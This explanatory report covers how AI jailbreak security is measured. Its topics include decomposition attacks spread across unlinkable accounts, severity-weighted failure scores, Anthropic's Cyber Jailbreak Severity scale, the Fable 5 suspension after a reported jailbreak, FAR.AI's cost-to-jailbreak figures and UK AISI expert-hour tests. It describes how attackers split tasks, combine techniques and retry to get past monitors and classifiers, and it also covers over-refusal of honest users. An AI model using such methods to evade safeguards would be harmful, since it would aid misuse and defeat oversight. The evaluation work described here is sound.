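Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* why better monitoring software may not be enough. Three accounts might each ask for one part of a task. They could all belong to one attacker, who combines the answers, or to three strangers with ordinary reasons for asking. If the service sees exactly the same requests and account details in both cases, any monitor must treat them the same way, so it either lets the attacker through or blocks honest users.

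They calculate how many honest requests a service must refuse to stop 91 computing tasks with 365 parts in total, assuming one honest user also asks for each part. To stop every task, the service has to block at least one part of each. It can't tell the attacker's request for that part from the honest user's, so it blocks both. It must therefore refuse at least 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 24.9%, even if the monitor always correctly identifies what is being requested.

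The researchers tested ten monitoring policies, each allowed to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On new kinds of task, the policies that stayed within these limits let attackers complete at least 99% of tasks on the first attempt and all of them within two. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers built the honest requests to match the attacker's, so these figures don't show how often real attacks would succeed.

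Monitoring works better when the service can recognise its regular users. If honest users kept stable identities and the attacker used new ones, an ideal monitor could stop every attack while blocking about 0.8% of the matching honest requests. Retries removed most of that advantage. Under a similar limit on blocking, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Sun and colleagues conclude that developers need something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks, a real cost for opening new accounts, or control over how people use the answers.

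Even a complete record of one company's traffic would not include the parts of a task that an attacker sends to another company or runs on their own computer. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the openly harmful step never reached the frontier model's developer.

### What a task-level measure counts

A task-level test starts with a list of harmful goals rather than harmful requests. The tester gives an attacker fixed resources, such as a weak model, a set number of accounts and a limit on requests, and counts how many goals the attacker reaches. The tester should judge completion by the outcome, as in the workplace checks, because each answer may look harmless on its own. Monitoring counts as a success only if it stops the task in time.

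The tester also needs to know what the attacker could do without the guarded model. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues call the difference misuse uplift:

misuse uplift = share of tasks completed using the guarded model − share the weak model completes alone

Suppose a test has 200 harmful tasks, and the model refuses 197 of them when asked outright, a refusal rate of 98.5%. An attacker who splits the tasks into harmless requests could complete 120, but monitoring stops 40 of those in time, leaving 80, a success rate of 40%. The weak model alone completes 30, or 15%, so the uplift is 25 percentage points.

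These figures hold only for the attacker in the test. Sun and colleagues recommend that testers state which requests the monitor can link, and whether new accounts or retries change the result. They also recommend including honest requests for the same parts, so the test measures over-refusal.

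## Weighing failures by severity

A task-level test still counts a forged parking permit and an attack on a power station as one completed task each, and a refusal rate likewise gives every request equal weight. Premise 6 of the argument is that all failures are equally grave, and almost nobody would defend it as stated. It is hard to improve on a plain count because people use "severe" to describe the subject of a request, the quality of the answer, and what the answer adds to an attacker's existing abilities.

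### Counting some failures more than others

Severity weighting means counting failures by how much harm they enable instead of counting each as one. The tester sorts the requests into tiers, gives each tier a weight w, and multiplies it by the number of failures f in that tier:

severity score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

If every weight is 1, the score is just the number of failures.

Suppose a test has 990 requests on minor matters, such as shoplifting, and 10 on catastrophic ones, such as nerve agents. Model A fails on 15 minor requests. Model B fails on 14 minor requests and one catastrophic request. Model C fails on 60 minor requests. A and B both have a refusal rate of 98.5%, while C has 94%. In the table, each minor failure has a weight of 1 and each catastrophic failure has a weight of W, which varies.

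| Model | W = 1 | W = 10 | W = 100 | W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 15 minor | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| B: 14 minor, 1 catastrophic | 15 | 24 | 114 | 1,014 |
| C: 60 minor | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A scores better than B whenever a catastrophic failure counts for more than a minor one, and the exact weight, W, changes only the size of the gap. C scores better than B only if W is above 46. Most people would put W far above 46 for nerve agents, which makes C, with a 94% refusal rate, safer than B, with 98.5%. They would find it much harder to agree on how many cases of card fraud equal one case of ransomware.

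Large weights also magnify the effect of chance. B failed on one of ten catastrophic requests, and the 95% Wilson interval for that result runs from 1.8% to 40%. With W at 1,000, B's score could be anywhere from about 190 to over 4,000, even if its minor failures stay at 14. A had no failures on the same ten requests, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The severity score puts A far ahead of B because of a single answer, and another test of the same size could easily reverse the order. A tester who wants to use large weights needs many more than ten requests in the top tier.

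### Limits for each tier

A model that answered all ten catastrophic requests and refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 99%, better than any of the three models above. Catastrophic requests make up only 1% of the test, so they can't move the average by more than one percentage point. A weighted score would show this failure if W were large, but a developer could still offset it by reducing minor failures. With W at 20, eliminating 20 answers about shoplifting would make up for one answer about nerve agents.

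Some harms can't be offset by good behaviour elsewhere, so a developer can set a separate failure limit for each severity tier. It might require a failure rate of at most 5% on minor requests and at most 0.1% on catastrophic ones, and hold back any model that exceeds either limit. Separate limits are also useful for assessing security against a determined attacker, who wants something from one tier and doesn't care how the model handles the others. They avoid the need to decide how many thefts equal a chemical attack, but someone still has to choose the limits and assign requests to tiers.

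A weighted score is more useful when failures are common and roughly comparable, for example when a developer is deciding which of several frequent problems to fix first. It also requires less testing, because supporting a 0.1% limit on catastrophic failures takes thousands of test requests of that severity.

Publishing results by hazard lets readers apply their own limits. Gray Swan does this in its tracker of 17 separate benchmarks. The tracker lists Gemini 4 Neon's rate of reward hacking (here, how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks) as 8.0%, separately from the model's results for chemical and biological weapons. An average of the three would not help a reader who is worried about only one.

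### Gravity, quality and capability gain

So far the weights have depended only on the subject of the request, so they reflect how much harm could result if the attacker received everything they asked for. But a failure on a serious topic may still do no harm, because the answer is wrong or the attacker could have found it in a library.

| What the model gives the attacker | Gravity of topic | Quality of answer | Capability gain |
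|---|---|---|---|
| A confused and mistaken account of a nerve agent | High | Low | None |
| An accurate summary of a textbook chapter on nerve agents | High | High | Low |
| A working attack on an unknown flaw in hospital software | High | High | High |
| A thorough plan for shoplifting | Low | High | Low |

Weighting by topic alone would give the first three answers the same weight. Rubrics such as StrongREJECT's would separate the first from the others but could give the textbook summary and the hospital attack the same score.

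0DIN, an AI security organisation, also scores quality. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules that each rate an answer from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. The modules cover subjects from chemical threats to copyright violations. Complete song lyrics could presumably score about as high as a complete account of a chemical weapon, so this score can't rank dangers by itself. 0DIN includes it in a composite score from 0 to 10.

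### How much quality a jailbreak costs

Getting past the safeguards can make the answers worse. In the tests of Constitutional Classifiers, disguises cut Claude Opus 4's score on science questions from 74% to 49% or even 32%.

The loss is larger than it looks because guessing alone would score 25% on these four-option questions. Opus 4 normally scores 49 points above that. This margin falls to 24 points under the milder attack, about half its normal size, and to 7 points under the harsher one, a seventh.

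The effect compounds in tasks with several steps. If an attacker needs correct answers to five questions of this difficulty, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 22% at normal accuracy, 2.8% at 49% accuracy and 0.3% at 32%. An attacker who can check each answer, for instance by running code, can discard the wrong ones and ask again, but someone mixing chemicals usually can't. A judge that scores only compliance would count the jailbreak as a full success in all these cases.

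However, this protection isn't dependable. Attackers can look for a disguise that reduces the model's accuracy less, and a more capable model might lose less accuracy under the same disguise.

### What counts as a gain

Capability gain is the difference between what an attacker can do with the jailbreak and what they could do with the tools they already had. It is similar to misuse uplift, which compares shares of completed tasks, but it can also describe a single finding.

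Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks treats the attacker's gain as larger if the output helps experts and not only novices. It treats the gain as smaller if only a few of the technique's many outputs work, because the attacker then has to supply the expert judgement that the model was supposed to replace.

Any measure of gain needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. Almost any competent answer about hacking is a gain for a novice who has only a search engine, but very few are for a professional who has scanning software and an open-weight model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called this baselining challenge an open question that might benefit from shared practices across the industry. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

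### Anthropic's four categories of cyber use

Developers also need some idea of gravity and gain when they decide what to block. Anthropic trains Fable 5's cyber classifiers to sort requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block until there are better ways to limit access to trusted users |
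| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from occasional mistakes |

An exploit is code or a method that uses a software flaw. Penetration testing is an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers far more than defenders, including some that defenders regularly carry out. These classifiers don't cover fraud and scams without a cyber element.

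Anthropic classes searching for a software flaw as low-risk if other widely available models can find that flaw, and high-risk otherwise. Its ranking of topics is therefore already based partly on capability gain, and the same request could move from high-risk to low-risk when a competitor releases a better model.

The precautionary blocking also complicates counting failures. Anthropic sets the classifiers to stop some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin larger than for any earlier model. If someone gets a request inside the margin past the classifiers, the safeguards have failed, but probably no harm follows. A wider margin gives attackers more opportunities to cause failures of this kind, but makes dangerous ones less likely.

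### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, one jailbreak took Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, offline for almost three weeks. Anthropic had released it and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

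After learning of Amazon's report, the US government imposed export controls on both models on June 12. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. The government seems to have meant the order to be temporary. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes White House adviser David Sacks as hoping that Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would return to general release.

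Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. Many less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin.

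The company still trained a new classifier to block the technique. On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

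Other models matched Fable 5 on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the outputs in the report added little to what attackers already had. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because an attacker could have used the same technique on harder software, where Fable 5's greater ability might have mattered. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but it had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion. Some outside support comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, which examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extremely strong.

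### What "over 99%" covers

Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases. This figure resembles a refusal rate but covers only uses of one known technique. It doesn't show how often other techniques fail, or whether an attacker could get past the new classifier by altering this one. Anthropic also doesn't give the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval.

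The refusal rate may also overstate the remaining danger. Anthropic says that in the very small fraction of cases that still get through, the model's answers may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the 1% of requests that it doesn't refuse barely matter, and someone who retries a hundred times gains little.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic is right about the technique, the classifier inconvenienced many legitimate users to block something that any of the tested models would have supplied. It may still have been worthwhile because it helped end a suspension that inconvenienced all legitimate users.

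Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks' unlock dangerous cyber capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6*, reported on July 10 that the jailbreaks appeared at least as severe as the ones that had led to the controls on Fable. The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks were universal, whereas Anthropic describes Amazon's technique as unlocking one borderline kind of behaviour. Counting known jailbreaks would give the two equal weight. But in July the industry had no agreed scale for checking whether one jailbreak was "at least as severe" as another.

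### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic had started on such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using Mythos in defensive security. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reported the publication of a draft on July 3. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale rates a jailbreak on four axes:

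| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools can do the same | The output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and tasks the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two simple tries |
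| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The first axis concerns hacking expertise and the third expertise with language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. The assessor adds the four scores to get one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

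A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain rates CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known it is. The Amazon technique would seem to belong at CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of it were right. If the technique could have found flaws that other models miss, the other three axes would count too, and its rating could be much higher.

An assessor can raise the calculated severity level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output that is dangerous on its own (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes more severe when combined with others.

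The CJS scale applies to techniques, while a failure in a refusal test is a single answer, so testers can't use CJS levels directly as weights. They could still grade each harmful answer by capability gain, the scale's first axis. The scale covers only cybersecurity, so they would need different criteria for other subjects.

### Log4Shell and the moving baseline

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool could. The capability gain would have been real, and the jailbreak would have rated above zero. A jailbroken model that did the same thing today would provide no capability gain, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak would rate CJS-0.

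The floor doesn't prevent this fall because it only limits what an assessor can do within one assessment, and a new assessment starts from the tools available at the time.

A falling severity rating helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first, because fixing one that gives attackers nothing they can't get elsewhere protects nobody. But it doesn't show that the world has become safer or that the safeguards have improved. If every leading developer released a model that could write the same dangerous code, a jailbreak of any one of them could rate low because the others were available. Each developer could then truthfully report low severity even though attackers had more power than before.

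0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes nearly the opposite approach. Severity rises with the "blast radius", the number of models and vendors that a technique affects. If one technique got ten rival models to write the same attack code, 0DIN would score it higher than if it worked on only one. On Anthropic's scale, the capability gain could be close to zero if the other nine models count as existing tools.

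A fair baseline should include what the other ten models give attackers, but not what they would provide only after the same jailbreak. If they supply the code on request, the jailbreak adds little. If all ten refuse ordinary requests, an attacker without the jailbreak can't get the code from any of them, so the gain is real and 0DIN's higher score is the better guide.

### What addition can miss

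Anthropic describes the CJS scale as logarithmic in spirit. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities, so when scores are summed, a large gain on a few tasks can count the same as a small gain on many. This is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of victims, as it does in most fraud, but less so when an attacker needs only one target.

Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gets a model to find one unknown flaw in power grid software might score 4 for capability gain, 0 for breadth, 1 for ease and 0 for discoverability, for a total of 5. A well-known trick that gives beginners slight help with many routine attacks might score 1, 3, 4 and 4, for a total of 12. The trick would rank higher, although most people would want the developer to deal with the power grid jailbreak first.

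Anthropic anticipated this and counts a single grave output as a reason to raise a level, but someone has to decide to raise it. A fixed rule, such as rating any jailbreak with the highest capability gain at least High, would not depend on that decision. It would serve the same purpose on the CJS scale as a limit for each tier serves for refusal rates.

The ban on lowering a level also protects less than it seems to, because it applies only after the assessor has scored the axes, and those scores are judgements too. An assessor who wanted a lower level could choose a more generous baseline and score the capability gain at zero.

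### From Anthropic's draft to an industry framework

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a framework that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, November 10, 2026). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The clearest change is that the proposal comes from an industry body, which can speak for competitors that might be reluctant to adopt one company's rules.

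Ferreira compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. After Anthropic announced its proposal, the newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* had already looked for lessons in two decades of experience with CVSS. A common scale would let a government compare a jailbreak of Fable with one of GPT-5.6, but the comparison wouldn't be reliable if each developer applied the scale differently to its own models.

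### Who does the grading

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers shouldn't be the only ones to grade their own failures. Developers like to advertise that their models withstand outside attacks, so admitting to a serious jailbreak damages their reputation. Many grade reports by criteria that outsiders can't see, and a finding that one developer treats as top severity may hardly concern another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. In its experience, developers listen to reports but dispute the severity of the findings and set their own timetable for fixing them.

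In the short term, they propose that every developer publish criteria detailed enough for an expert to tell whether a jailbreak qualifies as severe. Ideally, researchers could appeal a developer's grade to an independent expert. The developer could overrule that expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count such cases in published statistics, so regular under-grading would be visible. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them on one scale and coordinate fixes across companies. It would be modeled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws this way since 1988.

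Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale and want versions for other catastrophic risks. Publishing the scale answers part of their complaint, because outsiders can now use its criteria to dispute a rating, but only if they know about the jailbreak. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers publish their findings once they have agreed on the timing with the company. Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons forbids them to disclose even fixed jailbreaks without the company's permission. Outsiders therefore have the most difficulty checking ratings for jailbreaks involving these weapons, where the ratings matter most.

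It helps to involve developers in the grading because they can test a reported technique on their own models immediately and know which other safeguards would have stopped the attack. An independent grader would need access to dangerous outputs and would have to make many of the same judgements about baselines and weights. It would also have its own interests, as FAR.AI does because it provides outside testing. But a grader that handled reports about every company would have no product to protect and would at least apply the same baseline to all of them.

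## Measuring the effort needed to break a model

A severity rating describes what an attacker gets from a jailbreak. Some testers measure how much money, time or skill an attacker needs to find a jailbreak that works reliably.

An effort figure is closer to a security claim than a refusal rate, because readers can compare it with a particular attacker's resources. A cost of $300 deters almost nobody, while six months of work by a specialist team deters most lone criminals, though not a government. A refusal rate of 98.5% doesn't allow this comparison, because the same rate is consistent with very different amounts of effort. If every attempt has the same 1.5% chance of success and costs two cents, an attacker gets a harmful answer for $1.33 on average. If the model fails only on requests the attacker has no use for, the attacker can't get a useful answer however much they spend.

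Testers usually look for a universal jailbreak, because a serious project takes many questions and the attacker wants one technique that works on most of them.

### How FAR.AI searches for jailbreaks

In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking several leading models. Its technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, starts from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 support them, for example by changing the form of the text or adding a follow-up message.

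Software can combine these techniques in more than 100 million valid ways. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced tester built from techniques that tend to work. All of them were static, meaning that FAR.AI didn't adjust them to the model's answers.

The attacks had to get answers to 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, FAR.AI tested each combination in up to three rounds, separately for each model and domain. A combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in the first round and 12 of 24 in the second. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of all 72 (75%) in the third.

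FAR.AI also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any jailbreak. The second column shows how many got a harmful answer at least once.

| Model | Plain requests answered | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 of 360 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 360 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
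| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 360 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 360 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on plain requests, so a refusal test would have ranked them equally. But in FAR.AI's tests, 18 random combinations broke Gemini and none broke GPT-5.6 Sol. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also put Fable 5 at the top of its own ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

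The expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks far more often than the random ones, at 77% versus 6.3% on Grok 4.5 and 46% versus 1.8% on Gemini. Both kinds worked best on the same models and in the same domains, so experience mostly made existing weaknesses easier to exploit.

Much of Fable 5's result comes from blocking outside the model. Anthropic's service rejected every plain request in all five domains before the model began to answer. FAR.AI didn't measure over-refusal.

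The counts for the weaker models are probably too low. FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of harmful answers. If it missed them evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of harmful answers, so even a combination that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The misses must have been uneven, because FAR.AI found ten biological universal jailbreaks of the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding none on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of security in biology than it seems.

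### From attempts to dollars

FAR.AI calculates the cost in two ways. The simpler one divides the total spent on a search by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figures in the table imply that FAR.AI spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 found may be near-copies of each other.

The second calculation follows an attacker who takes combinations from the pool one at a time. The attacker tries each on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. A combination that passes gets a longer test of 103 attempts in total, and the attacker stops at the first one that proves reliable. With 103 attempts, a tester has an 80% chance of recognising that a technique with a true success rate of 85% beats the 75% threshold, and a 5% chance of wrongly accepting one that is only at the threshold. The expected cost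 is then:

cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × duplication factor

The number of attempts per combination is 8 plus 95 times the share of combinations that pass the first check. The number of combinations tried is the size of the pool divided by the number expected to pass both checks. The duplication factor is 1 if the successful combinations share no techniques and rises as they share more, because an attacker picking at random is less likely to find a single weakness than one of several.

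Suppose an attempt costs two cents and the pool has 1,000 combinations, of which 10% pass the first check and 20 pass both. On average, the attacker tries 50 combinations and makes 17.5 attempts at each. With a duplication factor of 1.5, the expected cost is $26.25.

The estimated cost of breaking a model depends heavily on how it is calculated. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch post, gives a cost of $24. The second calculation gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the first check and runs the full test on every combination. FAR.AI got the same ranking of models with every setting it tried for the second calculation, so the dollar figures are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

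### How finding nothing becomes $14,000

When no combination works, the second calculation divides by zero and the cost becomes infinite. FAR.AI therefore replaces the zero with 3, using the rule of three. If none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.3% of the whole space are. An attacker drawing from that space would need to try at least 333 on average, a third of the number FAR.AI tried. The lower limit on the attacker's cost, exactly $14,200, is therefore a third of the calculated cost of trying the whole pool, about $43,000.

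The $14,200 limit depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested. If it had tested ten times as many and still found nothing, the limit would have been about $142,000, even though the models were the same. The technical report gives the same $14,200 for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology on Grok 4.5. The formula uses each model's price per attempt, which should produce different figures, so FAR.AI seems to have applied one common limit.

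Comparing $58 with $14,200 also mixes the two calculations. Using the second calculation for both models gives Grok 4.5 a median cost of $164 across the five domains. This reduces the ratio between the models from about 245 to about 87, which is still very large for products on sale in the same month.

The most important restriction is that the $14,200 applies only to an attacker who draws random combinations from FAR.AI's pool. If the pool contains no universal jailbreak of Fable 5, such an attacker could spend millions without success, while one who uses another method might succeed for much less. FAR.AI's launch post says the result is "not a certificate of safety". The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Gleave, likewise describes the test as deliberately not the hardest possible, because it leaves out attacks that adapt.

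This omission can hide a large difference between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of either Claude Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. But according to SC Media, Anthropic's automated adaptive attacker succeeded 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 5.4% against Fable 5, a roughly tenfold difference that FAR.AI's test didn't detect. The two results don't contradict each other, because the attacker's tasks were mostly simple and didn't require a universal jailbreak.

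### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures effort as the working time its specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. The specialists adapt their attacks to each model. The best-known figures come from the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, and from a talk by Davies, one of the institute's researchers, in *State of Jailbreaks*.

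| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The first row is good evidence that safeguards can improve quickly, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. If both times come from single searches and testers find jailbreaks at a constant rate, two equally secure models would show a gap this large in this direction by luck about 2% of the time. The searches also differed, because the testers used an already public attack on the first model but had to invent one for the second. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric".

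The last row matters more to readers of a system card. The model was about 30 times as hard to break on biology as on other harms, because developers build their strongest safeguards for a few subjects. If a developer reported only the five hours, the figure would be accurate for biology but wouldn't show how hard the model is to break on fraud.

These times are for specialists, and the institute expects a novice would need far longer. They also depend on how skilled the specialists are when they test the model. Davies says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so a model that takes seven hours to break this year may be better protected than one that took seven hours last year.

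The institute attributes the gains mainly to developers' work on safeguards, not to more capable models. In data from its contest with Gray Swan, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. According to the summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

By the time of its trends report, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. This comparison was a stricter check than FAR.AI's, which didn't assess whether answers were correct.

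The institute's results for OpenAI's 2026 models continued the pattern. The Decoder reported that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card.

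FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This may be partly because OpenAI had patched the models against attacks it knew about, so FAR.AI tested better-protected versions. But the institute couldn't verify the final fix for GPT-5.5, and it expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to uncover similar attacks. More likely, people who adapt their attacks can find jailbreaks that fixed combinations of known techniques miss. For a determined expert attacker, "some within hours" is a better guide to the effort needed to break GPT-5.6 than "over $14,000".

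### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Fable 5 may be an exception to the institute's record. According to Anthropic, the US government, the institute and other outside testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak (Quartz, 2026).

Anthropic also ran a bug bounty. The company said in a statement quoted by ITPro that the bounty produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing. SC Media reports that participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks that worked only on specific tasks.

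The rule of three applies to hours as well as to requests. If participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours is compatible with a rate as high as about one per 330 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, ten people working full time would find one in less than a week on average.

This is still a strong result. If people like the bounty's participants needed only seven hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, the participants would almost certainly have found dozens. But the result doesn't show that no universal jailbreak exists, or even that finding one takes 1,000 hours.

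The two task-specific jailbreaks are more relevant for an attacker with one narrow goal. They occurred at a rate of one per 500 hours, with a 95% interval of about 140 to 4,100 hours per jailbreak.

The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of this calculation, because one person's hour of work can't always replace another's. Suppose a universal jailbreak takes one skilled person 60 hours to find, with each step building on the last. In a bounty, 100 people who each spent ten hours would never find it, and neither would 1,000. A total of 1,000 hours is more informative if readers also know how long the most persistent participants worked and how skilled they were.

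Claims of success need checking too. Soon after Fable 5 launched, a researcher claimed to have broken it. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available in public sources. A published time to the first jailbreak would depend on whether the tester counted cases like this.

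### What the price leaves out

FAR.AI's figures cover the fees for using the models. They leave out the work of building the toolkit and the pay of the expert who chose the 500 combinations. FAR.AI warns that the figures assume an attacker who already has the toolkit, so someone starting from nothing would pay more. The figures also exclude the cost of replacing banned accounts, which could be high for a criminal who sent as many prompts as FAR.AI did, several hundred thousand.

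Other omissions make attacks look more expensive than they are. The price covers finding a jailbreak, which has to be done only once. If someone spends $14,200 on a universal jailbreak and sells it to 1,000 people, each could pay as little as $14.20. If the finder posts it online, everyone else pays almost nothing until the developer fixes it. The 10 minutes in the institute's comparison, for example, is how long experts took to find and apply somebody else's discovery. An effort figure therefore mainly measures the first attacker's work, and it should be dated because later attackers may need much less.

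Prices also go out of date when developers release new models. FAR.AI measured its prices in June and July 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since. Gray Swan's tracker covers some of these, but its single-attempt rates can't be converted into hours or dollars.

A high price for one model may not protect anyone if another model will do. An attacker who wants help with a chemical weapon can choose among all the models that are capable enough, so the cost that matters is the lowest one:

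attacker's cost = smallest cost of breaking any model that can do the task

By FAR.AI's second calculation, a universal jailbreak for chemical requests costs $102 on Grok 4.5 and $307 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If either model can do what an attacker needs, it doesn't matter to them whether jailbreaking Fable 5 costs $14,200 or $14 million. Fable 5's safeguards matter for tasks that weaker models can't do. Even for those tasks, they mainly delay attackers and give defenders time to prepare, because the institute expects any given capability to become cheaper to develop and so to spread to less protected models.

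FAR.AI addresses this problem with its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which it published with the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, nobody should be able to use a known or easily discovered combination of the 67 techniques to get reliable, usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI based the standard on defences that several developers already use and have described publicly, so a developer can meet it without new research. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

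The institute's work on GPT-5.6 suggests that an adaptive attacker may still easily break a model that meets the standard. If a model fails the standard, someone with a few hundred dollars and the right software can break it. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed, and if only one is fixed, an attacker who could have used either can still use the other.

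## How to report results so that readers can judge security

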